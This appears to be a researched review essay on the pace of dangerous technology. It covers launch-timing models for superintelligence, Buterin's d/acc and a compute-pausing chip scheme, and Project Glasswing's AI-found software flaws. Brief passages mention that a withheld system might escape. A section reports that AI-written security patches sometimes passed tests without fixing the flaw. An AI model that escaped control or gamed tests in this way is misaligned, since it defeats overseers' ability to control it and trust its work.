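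This history supports the Acemoglu model's case for subsidies better than its case for a carbon price. Europe's carbon market opened in 2005, and its prices stayed low for most of the period in which solar power became competitive. China started a national carbon market in 2021, when its factories already dominated solar manufacturing.

The International Renewable Energy Agency put the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants at about 42 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and 4 cents in 2024. These figures exclude the cost of storing power for the night, though battery prices have also fallen by about 90% since 2010. In the first half of 2025, solar panels produced 8.8% of the world's electricity, and renewable sources together produced more than coal for the first time, according to the research group Ember.

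Cheap solar power has not yet ended the harm from fossil fuels. The Global Carbon Project estimated that carbon dioxide emissions from these fuels reached another record in 2025, because demand for energy was growing too. Some of the latest fall in solar prices may be temporary, since China's largest manufacturers have been selling panels at a loss. Still, without any country having to ban coal first, governments turned solar power from an expensive niche technology into one of the cheapest sources of electricity.

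### How far the solar example extends

Solar power was an unusually favourable case. Sandberg lists three conditions, from earlier work on technological fixes, under which a technology is likely to solve a social problem: it acts directly on the cause, people can agree on whether it works, and researchers have an existing technology to improve. Solar panels met all three, because they replace the burning of coal, anyone can measure their output, and engineers had a working cell from 1954. The harm from burning fossil fuels was also known, and customers wanted electricity regardless of its source.

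A defence against an engineered plague has fewer of these advantages. Developers may not know which germ to prepare for, and nobody will buy the product in quantity until an outbreak begins. The Acemoglu model is so hopeful because a technology such as solar power weakens coal by taking its customers, but a vaccine does not weaken terrorists in this way. Funders should therefore expect to support many defences permanently, whereas a substitute may eventually pay for itself.

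Time is another limit. Solar power took more than half a century to go from the laboratory to being cheap. If a danger may arrive within a few years, a defence developed at that pace would come too late unless it were already nearly finished.

People also misjudge what a technology will do. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no value in the work and let him publish it. American engineers then used it to build stealth aircraft. People can misjudge substitutes too. Refrigerator makers adopted gases called CFCs because they were safer than toxic ammonia, but decades later scientists discovered that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer.

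Some risks can be foreseen despite such failures. Before anyone built a nuclear weapon, physicists knew it would be far more destructive than ordinary bombs, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the risk follows from a technology's defining feature, when progress comes in small steps, or when the technology spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects. Prediction is hardest for general-purpose technologies such as AI.

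### Whether a technology protects or threatens

Nielsen's most serious criticism is that well-informed people often disagree about which technologies count as protective. Vitalik Buterin, who later built a programme around defensive technologies, faces the same difficulty. Nielsen gives five examples:

| Technology | Why it might reduce risk | Why it might increase risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons that survive a first strike | They deter an attack | They can devastate another country |
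| A missile shield | It stops incoming missiles | Its owner can attack with less fear of retaliation |
| Brain-computer interfaces | They might help people keep up with superintelligence | Companies or governments could use them to control people |
| Vaccines | They prevent disease | An attacker could vaccinate its own side and release the germ |
| Geoengineering | It could limit global warming | It could disrupt the Indian monsoon and threaten food supplies |

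He thinks vaccines clearly reduce risk on balance, and the case against them depends on somebody planning biological warfare. The missile shield is harder to assess because whether it protects people depends on the owner's intentions, the rival's fears and the other weapons on both sides, so engineers cannot settle the question by studying the shield alone.

In 2002 Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, but Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. Bostrom also regarded work on superintelligence as protective. Few people do now, though Nielsen has come to think it may eventually be essential for developing defences. Nielsen suspects that people judge technologies partly by whichever danger they hear most about, which in 2002 was nanotechnology.

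Nielsen wonders whether the category is clear enough to be useful. He keeps it but wants independent reviewers with different backgrounds to reassess each project regularly. This is close to Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that people can correct. Such reviews would also help counter the lobbyists who will target any official with the power to label technologies as safe or risky.

Interest groups can influence which technologies a government blocks or promotes. Canada banned margarine for most of the years from 1886 to 1949, largely because of pressure from dairy farmers. American law requires fuel companies to blend ethanol from maize into petrol, partly to reduce emissions, and farm states defend the rule strongly. In 2022 Tyler Lark and colleagues estimated that this ethanol was probably at least 24% worse for the climate than petrol. Other researchers dispute the figure, but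 those who benefit from the mandate have a reason to defend ethanol whether or not the estimate is right.

Leaving the choice to the market would avoid some of this lobbying, and markets sometimes supply safety. After three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed within a year, rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer planes because passengers could see the danger and refuse to fly. Nielsen argues that this process works badly when the harm is delayed, hard to measure, or falls on people who did not buy the product. Climate change and engineered plagues have all these features, so somebody other than customers has to pay for protection.

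### Bans as one of the tools

Nielsen also thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly in 2002. He writes that locks on a house are worth having even though they will not stop a determined burglar. He adds that a technology's commercial potential can change. For example, opponents of nuclear power seem to have stopped or delayed some types of reactor by making them too expensive to develop, without a ban. Whether or not that was good, it shows that public pressure can change the order in which technologies arrive.

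The same is true of control over a scarce tool. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. In 2018, the United States pressed for limits on their sale to China. People in the industry told Nielsen that ASML's lead is surprisingly hard to copy, and he thinks a rival might need well over a decade to catch up.

The worked example supports his view. Delaying the danger by two years removes as much risk as bringing the defence forward by two years, so a ban can work even if it eventually fails, as long as it lasts until the defence is ready. The ban has to be narrow enough not to delay the defence too, and if a single violation would be fatal, nobody can violate it before then.

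Sandberg puts more hope in acceleration, partly because it is easier to win support for. Scientists fight limits on their funding but welcome new money, so a government can often expand protective research without much opposition. That support is a good reason to begin with acceleration, but it does not help when nobody knows how to build the protection.

By 2019 Bostrom wanted scientists to avoid some lines of research, such as laser enrichment of uranium, which could let a country make bomb fuel in a smaller plant with less energy. He doubted that slightly cheaper nuclear power would be worth making weapons easier to build. He wrote that the world would probably be safer if enriching uranium became harder.

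## How long to wait: models of the best pace, 2019 to 2026

Putting defences first makes a new technology less dangerous, but someone still has to decide when to use it. Since 2019, economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of that decision. Some models support moving quickly and others support delay, mostly because their assumptions differ about how people learn, what people value and where the danger comes from.

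### A simple launch decision

Suppose one decision-maker controls the launch of superintelligence. Each year of delay, a share *m* of the people who could have benefited die of other causes. Meanwhile safety research reduces *p*, the chance that the launch kills everyone. Someone alive today benefits only by surviving until the launch at time *t* and then seeing it go well, which has probability

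e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *p*(*t*)).

Waiting raises this probability as long as the yearly fall in *p* is greater than *m* × (1 − *p*).

About 0.8% of the world's people die each year. If the risk *p* starts at 20% and halves every five years, it falls at first by about 2.8 percentage points a year, while deaths during the wait lower a person's chance of benefiting by 0.64 points a year. The two effects become equal after about 9.4 years, when *p* has reached 5.5%. A person's chance of benefiting is then 88%, compared with 80% from an immediate launch. If *p* halves only every 50 years, it falls by less than 0.3 points in the first year, and waiting any length of time lowers the chance of benefiting. With these numbers, waiting helps only if the risk halves in less than about 22 years.

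The calculation gives no value to the years people live before the launch. Counting them changes the result little if a successful launch lets people live for many centuries, but changes it more if the launch adds only a few decades.

Leaving out future generations matters much more. For someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival, the main risk of waiting is that something else, such as a nuclear war, destroys civilisation first. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year, the best wait rises from 9.4 years to 24. If launch risk halves only every 50 years, the best wait rises from zero to about 79 years. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed launch risk against background risk in a similar way. He was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and warned that selfish actors should be willing to accept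 more.

### Bostrom's answer for people now alive

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom asked which launch date would give people now alive the longest expected lives. He assumed that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. After a successful launch, medicine would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies about 1,400 more years. Launching now is then better than never launching if

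(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

When waiting is possible, the best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

*p** = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*).

Here *m*₀ is the death rate before the launch, *m*₁ the death rate after a successful one, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom's results include these waiting times:

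| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate or slow pace. If the risk falls very quickly, a short wait is enough. If it barely falls, people die during a long wait that adds little safety.

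The best launch date can change greatly depending on what people value. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, Bostrom's basic calculation favours launching immediately. Discounting future years by 3% annually increases the best wait to 29 years, because distant centuries then count for little. If life after the launch is also twice as good, launching immediately is best again.

The death rate matters even more. Bostrom set *m*₀ at 2.5% a year to match an average of 40 remaining years of life. But deaths are concentrated in old age, and only about 0.8% of people die in a given year. With 0.8% in his formula, a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year justifies a wait of almost 11 years instead of eight months. The true wait would be slightly shorter, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. Bostrom's case for short delays therefore depends partly on a simplification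 that overstates how many people would die in the first decade of waiting.

### Why Bostrom would pause late

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once superintelligence is ready to launch, because researchers can then study the real system. In one scenario, superintelligence becomes available in five years, and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. After that, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for another year, before progress slows again. The best pause after the system becomes available is about nine months if the starting risk is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%.

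If people could also speed up development in this scenario, Bostrom would have them build the system at once, pause for 1.3 years, and launch it 3.7 years before it would otherwise have been available. His summary is "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

This advice depends on the late burst of safety progress, which nobody has observed. It also assumes that a developer can safely hold back a finished system, but thieves might steal it, it might escape, or a rival might launch first. Rushing to finish the system could also use up the lead that the developer would need for the pause.

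In another version, developers test the system as they improve it and decide whether to launch after seeing the results. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk, so one with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass four times out of five. Such tests identify very dangerous systems more reliably than moderately dangerous ones. The results can lengthen or shorten the wait, but testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on them.

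The old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch than the young and comfortable, who lose less by waiting. An effective treatment for ageing that did not depend on superintelligence would make long delays less harmful for everyone.

Critics in the online discussion of Bostrom's paper objected to judging the launch only by the welfare of people now alive. One argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Another pointed out that living people also want their children to flourish and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he does not consider this standard the whole of ethics, but that it may be part of a sensible view. He added that governments already spend far more on current citizens than on distant generations. That is true, but a government can favour its current citizens and still regard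 human extinction as much worse than their deaths alone.

### When a pause might not end

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. One is that a "brief moratorium" becomes permanent. He compares the decision-makers to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Even consistent people might delay forever if each new generation in charge is young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades.

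In the launch calculation, waiting 9.4 years raises the chance of benefiting from 80% to 88%, but a 9% chance that the pause never ends would cancel the gain. That 9% threshold comes from valuing a permanent pause no more than extinction, which is far too harsh, since people would go on living as they do now. If a world without superintelligence is worth half as much as a successful launch, the pause is worthwhile unless the chance that it becomes permanent exceeds about 20%.

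How likely a pause is to become permanent depends on who imposes it. Bostrom worries least about a leading company that uses its lead to pause for safety work, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. He worries more about a government moratorium, especially one that grows out of a political movement against AI. A tightly enforced international ban carries the greatest risk, because development could not continue anywhere. Strict enforcement makes such a ban effective, but also makes it harder to end if it proves mistaken.

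Biologists ended the recombinant DNA pause after seven months, having planned a meeting to review it, while Italy has had no working nuclear power station since 1990. Agreeing on a review date would reduce the risk that a pause becomes permanent, but the pause could then end before the safety work was done.

Bostrom also warns that chips and algorithms may keep improving during a pause. Developers could make a sudden leap when the pause ends, leaving less time to adapt than steady progress would. In that case, *p* might not fall at all during the wait.

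### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considered AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction in each year of use. He asked how long society should keep using it, assuming society can stop at any time and keep the wealth it has gained.

The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Markus' Academy (2023) describes a lecture in which Jones began with logarithmic utility, meaning that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Suppose a year of life is now worth six times a year's consumption, a figure in line with what people accept for doing risky jobs. The best time to stop is then

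*T* = 1 ÷ *d* − *v* ÷ *g* = 1 ÷ 0.01 − 6 ÷ 0.1 = 40 years,

where *d* is the yearly risk of extinction, *v* the value of a year of life and *g* the growth rate. By then people would be 55 times as rich, but there would have been a one in three chance of extinction. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, the formula would give −10 years, meaning that society should never use the technology.

Jones also considered cases in which extra consumption loses value faster. If each doubling of consumption adds half as much wellbeing as the one before, society should stop after about 4.5 years, with people 57% richer and a total extinction risk of about 4%. Wellbeing also has a ceiling in this case. If life today is worth 6, unlimited wealth would raise its value only to 7, so it would not justify an extinction risk above one in seven. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so a large enough gain could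 justify almost any risk.

Longer lives would justify taking more risk, because people would be trading a risk to their lives for extra years of life. If AI halved the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, and people discounted the future by 1% a year, the present value of a lifetime would rise by a third. That would justify a one-off extinction risk of up to 25%, even if nobody became richer. This is why Bostrom, who assumes lives of 1,400 years, can accept risks that would seem reckless if AI only made people richer.

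Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended Jones's original choice to include pausing to work on safety. In August 2025 he reported that a coding error had hidden better solutions; in the corrected program, a pause was best in some cases. Jones later turned to how much society should spend to reduce the risk, the subject of a paper listed in Jones (2025), *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. American regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death would be worth over $100,000 a person, more than a year's output per head.

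### Acemoglu and Lensman on gradual adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman ask how quickly different industries should adopt a new technology. They assume that it improves faster than the old one but may turn out to have disastrous uses, and that some industries will be unable to switch back if a disaster happens. They suggest, for example, that schools might be unable to get rid of AI chatbots even after it became clear that the chatbots harmed learning.

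An industry should adopt the new technology when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss:

*aN* − *O* > *bλh* × [*O* ÷ (*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*k* − *a*)*N* ÷ (*ρ* − *g*ₙ)].

Here *N* and *O* are the quality of the new and old technologies, *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ are their growth rates, and *ρ* is the discount rate. The parameter *a* measures how well the new technology suits the industry, and *k* measures how much harm it would do there after a disaster. On the right, *b* is the current belief that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the yearly chance that it arrives if it is coming, and *h* is the chance that the industry cannot switch back. The term in square brackets is the lost output of the old technology plus the lasting damage from the new one.

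Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. Suppose the initial belief is 20%, and a disaster that is coming arrives at a rate of 10% a year. The new technology starts out 20% more productive, the old one improves by 1% a year, the discount rate is 5%, and half of industries cannot switch back. The table gives the most harm an industry could risk, as a multiple of its output:

| Years without a disaster | Belief that one is coming | Limit if the new technology improves 3% a year | Limit if it improves 4% a year |
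|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | No adoption | No adoption |
| 10 | 8.4% | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 3.3% | 6.1 | 4.2 |
| 30 | 1.2% | 18.4 | 11.7 |

Adoption should start in the least dangerous industries and speed up later. Surprisingly, adoption should be slower when the technology improves faster, because a more capable technology does more damage after a disaster, and most of its benefits lie so far in the future that a short delay reduces their value only slightly.

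Acemoglu and Lensman expect companies to adopt a new technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the harm. Companies may also adopt it first in the wrong industries. AI-generated disinformation, for instance, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. Separate taxes for each industry could correct this. If officials cannot set them, they could ban the technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk looks low enough.

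The case for delay depends on how people learn about harms. In the main version of the model, evidence about a disaster arrives over time, even if few industries use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that regulators learn from its use in the real world. They then learn little by waiting, and faster adoption is generally better because it reveals harms sooner. Gans finds the case for faster adoption even stronger when people can reverse it.

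Either assumption may hold for AI in schools or offices, since some problems appear in laboratory tests and others only among millions of users. A trial in a few places would provide the evidence Gans wants while limiting the damage that worries Acemoglu and Lensman. Learning from use makes no sense for a launch that might kill everyone, because if it did, nobody would be left to apply the lesson.

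### Aschenbrenner and Trammell on growing out of danger

In Jones's calculation, a society that stops using AI is safe. Leopold Aschenbrenner, by contrast, thought people may already have technologies that could destroy them but not enough wealth to spend much on safety. He called this a "time of perils" and argued that faster growth could shorten it, even if growth raised the risk at first.

Aschenbrenner later developed the argument with the economist Philip Trammell in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), which gives two reasons why speeding up all technology could reduce total risk. People would spend less time at each dangerous level of technology, and they would sooner become rich enough to give up more consumption for safety. Yearly risk may therefore rise and then fall as a society gets richer, as some kinds of pollution have done.

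Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.2%. If technology stands still, the risk stays at 0.2% and a catastrophe is certain eventually. If growth and safety spending reduce the risk by 1% of its level each year, the chance of a catastrophe ever happening is about 18%. If everything moves twice as fast, so that the risk shrinks by 2% a year, the chance is about 10%.

Whether the risk shrinks depends on a race between danger and protection. In simplified form,

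yearly risk = constant × *C*ᵃ ÷ *S*ᵇ,

where *C* is consumption and *S* is the amount of protection. Take *a* = 2 and *b* = 1. If consumption and protection both grow by 2% a year, the risk rises by about 2% a year. If a richer society shifts its spending so that consumption grows by 1% and protection by 3%, the risk falls by about 1%. Aschenbrenner concedes that if danger grows very quickly with the economy and safety research runs into diminishing returns, a catastrophe may be unavoidable.

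Jones's society is cautious about AI because extra consumption quickly loses value as people get richer. This also gives richer people more reason to pay for protection. If each doubling of consumption adds half as much wellbeing as the last, a year of life worth six times annual consumption today will be worth 13 times annual consumption when people are twice as rich.

In the latest version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and could easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. But the result requires that some dangerous technology already exists, and it assumes that danger is mainly a risk people face every year they spend at a given level of technology. If each new invention carries a one-off risk instead, moving faster only brings those risks forward, and rushing may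 increase them by leaving less time for checks.

Growing wealth may not make the world safer if countries fear one another. In a discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the 2019 version of Aschenbrenner's paper, one reader argued that fear of conquest can drive spending on dangerous technology however rich people are. The history of nuclear weapons gives this some support. The world's stock of warheads grew for four decades while incomes rose, reached about 70,000 in 1986, and fell sharply as the Cold War ended. That political change seems to explain the fall better than growing wealth does.

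### Evidence that could narrow the disagreement

The choice between speed and delay turns on several questions of fact:

| Question | Favours speed | Favours delay | Data that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| How quickly does safety improve? | Very slowly, or so fast that a short wait is enough | Steadily over several years | Failure rates of equally capable AI systems built in different years |
| How do people discover harms? | Mostly by using the technology | Through testing, or simply with time | The share of known harms that developers found before release |
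| Can people withdraw the technology? | Yes | No | Attempts to remove it from schools, companies and public services |
| Where does the danger come from? | Years spent with existing technology | Each new step | Accidents and near misses, compared with the pace of development |
| Do richer societies buy more safety? | Yes, much more | No, because rivalry continues | Spending on safety and weapons as incomes rise |

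Safety progress is the easiest of these to start measuring, but a falling failure rate may not mean that *p* is falling. Developers usually build more capable systems as they learn to make existing ones safer. Researchers would need to compare systems of similar ability, then check whether newer systems are safer after accounting for their greater power to do harm. Even then, researchers may learn little from ordinary failures about the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

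Economists have some evidence on how much more people will pay for safety as their incomes grow. If the value of consumption grows logarithmically and a year of life is worth six times annual consumption, a 10% rise in income should raise the value people place on avoiding death by about 12%. If extra consumption loses value faster, as in Jones's more cautious case, the rise should be about 22%. Kip Viscusi and Clayton Masterman's 2017 comparison across countries suggests about 10%, while Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn's study of American wages between 1940 and 1980 suggests 15% to 17%.

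Both estimates are closer to Jones's logarithmic case, which favours using AI for longer, but they also weaken Aschenbrenner and Trammell's hope that growing wealth will lead people to buy much more protection. Both come from people whose incomes rose by ordinary amounts over decades, so they are a poor guide to how anyone would value becoming 55 times as rich.

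## Building defences first: defensive acceleration, 2023 to 2026

Delaying a dangerous technology helps only if people use the time to prepare. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has tried to work out what they should build. In *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), he called his programme d/acc, a play on "e/acc" (effective accelerationism), an online movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible.

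Buterin shares much of that enthusiasm. Life expectancy rose so much in the twentieth century that even the world wars look like brief dips on a chart, and he thinks delaying such progress by a decade would be extremely harmful. But he does not think the profit motive reliably leads people to develop the right technologies. He points out that the ozone layer is recovering and solar panels are cheap because people deliberately worked towards both.

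### What the "d" stands for

The "d" in d/acc stands for differential, defensive, decentralised and democratic. Differential development is Bostrom's principle of speeding up some technologies and not others. Defensive technologies make it easier to protect people than to attack them. Decentralised technologies do not require everyone to trust a single government or company, and democratic ones let the people affected challenge the rules.

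Buterin thinks defence and freedom support each other. Switzerland could hand most power to its cantons partly because mountains made it hard to invade, whereas the open Eurasian steppe favoured conquerors. He wants technology to make the world more like Switzerland. But he concedes that where central power is weak, local strongmen can rob and oppress people. Terrain that keeps out invaders can also protect these strongmen, so easy defence does not guarantee good government.

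*d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) describes the risks of dropping any one part of the programme. Without the focus on defence, the world stays at risk of catastrophe, or of a ruler who takes permanent control by promising protection. Without decentralisation, the authority in charge of safety can become the danger. Without acceleration, people lose the benefits of progress and whoever cheats gets ahead. Buterin accepts that restraint has worked so far against the spread of nuclear weapons, but doesn't expect it to work forever.

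### Which technologies count

Buterin sorts defensive technologies into four fields. Two protect the physical world, one at large scales and the other at microscopic scales. The other two protect information, and he separates them by whether people can easily agree on who the attacker is.

| Field | Buterin's examples | How they spread control |
|---|---|---|
| Physical resilience | Satellite internet; ways to live without long supply chains | Communities can manage when distant suppliers fail |
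| Biology | Air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, cheap tests, open-source vaccines | Local laboratories can make vaccines, and governments need less compulsion |
| Cyber defence (the attacker is obvious) | Security chips in phones; proofs that reveal one fact and nothing else | People can prove their citizenship without giving their name |
| Information defence (people dispute who the attacker is) | Prediction markets; Community Notes, which adds corrections to posts on X | Users with different politics judge claims, instead of officials |

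Biology shows best how such defences could work together. Suppose each infected person would infect three others. Clean air in buildings halves that to 1.5. If 60% of people also test themselves and stay at home when infected, and this cuts their own transmission by 60%, the number becomes

1.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.96.

The outbreak then shrinks, because each case leads to less than one new case on average. Without the clean air, each case would lead to 1.92 new cases, and the outbreak would grow. The figures are invented, but they show why Buterin hopes several imperfect measures could stop a pandemic without lockdowns. Unlike a vaccine, the measures also work against a germ nobody predicted.

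Some of his examples fit the programme less well. The satellite service Starlink kept Ukraine online after Russia invaded, but it also made the country more dependent on one company and its owner, Elon Musk. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships.

### Why the programme includes a brake

People who work on AI safety made the criticism that Buterin found most convincing, which was that his defences might take 50 years to build while superintelligence might arrive within six. In 2023 he had offered little more than a general appeal not to build risky forms of superintelligence. In 2025 he proposed two ways to slow AI development.

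Buterin would start with liability, which would let people sue over the harm an AI system causes. He would apply it first to users, because they decide what the system does, and this would push developers towards tools that follow a person's instructions. Many users could not pay for a catastrophe, so he would also include the companies that build AI or offer it as a service. His most original suggestion is to extend liability to the owners of equipment that an AI system hacks and uses to cause a disaster. A power company, for example, would then have a strong reason to secure its computers. Liability would do little about armed forces, which Buterin considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

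If liability were not enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He calls this a "soft pause". One way to build it would work as follows:

1. Manufacturers fit a secure chip to the hardware used in large data centres, but not to laptops or phones.
2. Each week the chip needs fresh digital signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties.
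3. The same signatures unlock every machine, so nobody can exempt a favoured company or army.
4. If the signatures stop, the data centres stop, and only consumer devices keep running.

Training that now takes three months would take two and a half years with a tenth of the computing power, and 25 years with a hundredth. Better algorithms would shorten these times, but probably not by enough to cancel out a pause of a year or two.

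The brake follows from building defences first, because delaying a danger can remove as much risk as finishing the defence sooner. Buterin calls both measures temporary because he expects that laptops will probably match today's supercomputers in about five years, and the defences have to be ready by then.

Because the hardware needs all three signatures, any one body could shut down most of the world's AI by refusing to sign, whether because of a real warning, a false alarm or a political quarrel. He does not discuss this weakness. Under this design a veto would trigger enforcement, rather than block it as was feared in the Baruch Plan negotiations. A pause would also take computing power from the people using AI to build defences. Giving three bodies this much power fits poorly with a programme that distrusts central control.

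Buterin replies that the limits would apply equally to everyone. He contrasts this with Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States win the AI race and then force China to accept limits. The locks would also depend less on goodwill than a company's pledge to slow down does. But governments would first have to agree to install them, and chips already in use do not have them.

### Who has built on the idea

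Some of the money came from a large windfall of Shiba Inu coins, a joke cryptocurrency, which Buterin received in 2021. The windfall paid for CryptoRelief, which supports medical research in India, and Balvi, which funds work against airborne disease, including air-quality monitors, ultraviolet light and vaccines. Balvi requires the results to be open source.

Supporters held a one-day summit at an Ethereum conference in November 2024, with a *d/acc closing panel* (Buterin, Hanson and Dourado, 2024). Entrepreneur First, which helps people found companies, started a related programme called def/acc, according to the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

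Open-source defences are hard to fund because anyone can use them for free. Buterin has been testing a method called deep funding, in which jurors answer small questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. Competing AI models then estimate the answers for thousands of other pairs, and the models that agree best with the jurors determine how the money is divided. He hopes this will reward obscure but essential software, which funding based on popularity tends to miss.

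80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* applies similar reasoning to AI itself. It recommends speeding up AI tools that check facts, forecast events, negotiate or verify agreements, so that people have them before more dangerous systems arrive. Companies will build some of these tools anyway, for example to forecast financial markets, so it recommends focusing on the ones that markets neglect. It also warns that better forecasting could make AI systems better at planning, which might be dangerous. It suggests that a few hundred people work on such tools for now, because nobody yet knows which will help.

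### Project Glasswing

The idea had its first large test in 2026, in software security. On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to Microsoft, Apple, Google, the Linux Foundation and other defenders. Anthropic had found that the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company wanted defenders to repair important programs before attackers had a similar model.

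The model was very good at finding flaws. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Repair was much slower. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) counts flaws in open-source software, which is often maintained by volunteers, and on 2 November its figures fell sharply at each stage:

1. Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws.
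2. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009.
3. Maintainers, the people who look after the software, had received 5,087 reports. Of these, 3,225 had gone to them without an independent check.
4. Maintainers had released fixes for 629.

Even a released fix protects only those who install it, and the dashboard does not measure how many have.

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted even fewer repairs. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that he found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains why his count is lower than 629. Garrity counted only flaws with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while the higher number includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied. The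 higher number is the better measure of repair, but neither includes what companies such as Microsoft fixed in their own products, so the public record probably understates what Glasswing achieved.

The backlog still grew. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 reports and 97 fixes by 22 May. Over the next 23 weeks, maintainers received about 149 reports a week and fixed about 23. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the 4,458 reports still open in November, even if no more arrived. This estimate is rough because many reports were recent and some will turn out to be wrong. However, the share of reported flaws with a fix doubled from 6% to 12%.

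### Why repair is slower

A model can search thousands of programs at once, but someone who knows a program has to decide whether each report is right, how serious the flaw is and how to fix it without breaking something else. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that curl had published, 19 were not security flaws, six were minor and nine were still awaiting a decision, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

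VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, which may explain some of its harsh tone, but Anthropic also says human checking is the limiting step. In October, Anthropic launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a search and check the results themselves. This removes the queue at Anthropic but shifts the checking to maintainers, who were already short of time.

Checking reports before sending them can help. Cornelißen's much smaller project verifies every flaw before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it has reported in 15 programs. He is describing his own work, and 120 reports are easier to handle than 5,000, but the contrast suggests that maintainers respond better to a few reliable reports than to many uncertain ones.

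AI could also write the repairs. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models of mid-2026 to fix six serious and complex flaws. Few of the repairs closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved. Some fixed only part of the flaw, and others passed the tests without removing the cause. Companies have since released better models, and six difficult cases are weak evidence of how well AI handles simple repairs, so the bottleneck in writing repairs may ease sooner than the shortage of people to check them.

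### More flaws and faster alarms

By mid-November 2026, researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025. Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, cites VulnCheck's view that researchers found most of them with AI's help. Most of these flaws probably existed already, so the rise does not mean that software suddenly got worse.

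Even if attackers exploit only a small, steady share of flaws, doubling the total would about double the number exploited. At a rate of 1.4%, for example, 100,000 flaws would mean 1,400 exploited, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025. So far, attackers have exploited only two of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck identified as found by Anthropic.

Two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind some 70% of websites, caused an emergency in October. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that researchers had noticed bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they did not seem exploitable. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif used AI to show that they were. A flaw that was once safe to ignore may become urgent when AI makes attackers more skilled.

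PHP's maintainers released fixes on 21 October. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts to exploit the flaws came four days earlier. Administrators around the world hurried to install the fixes, and Whittaker judges that they largely averted a wave of mass hacking.

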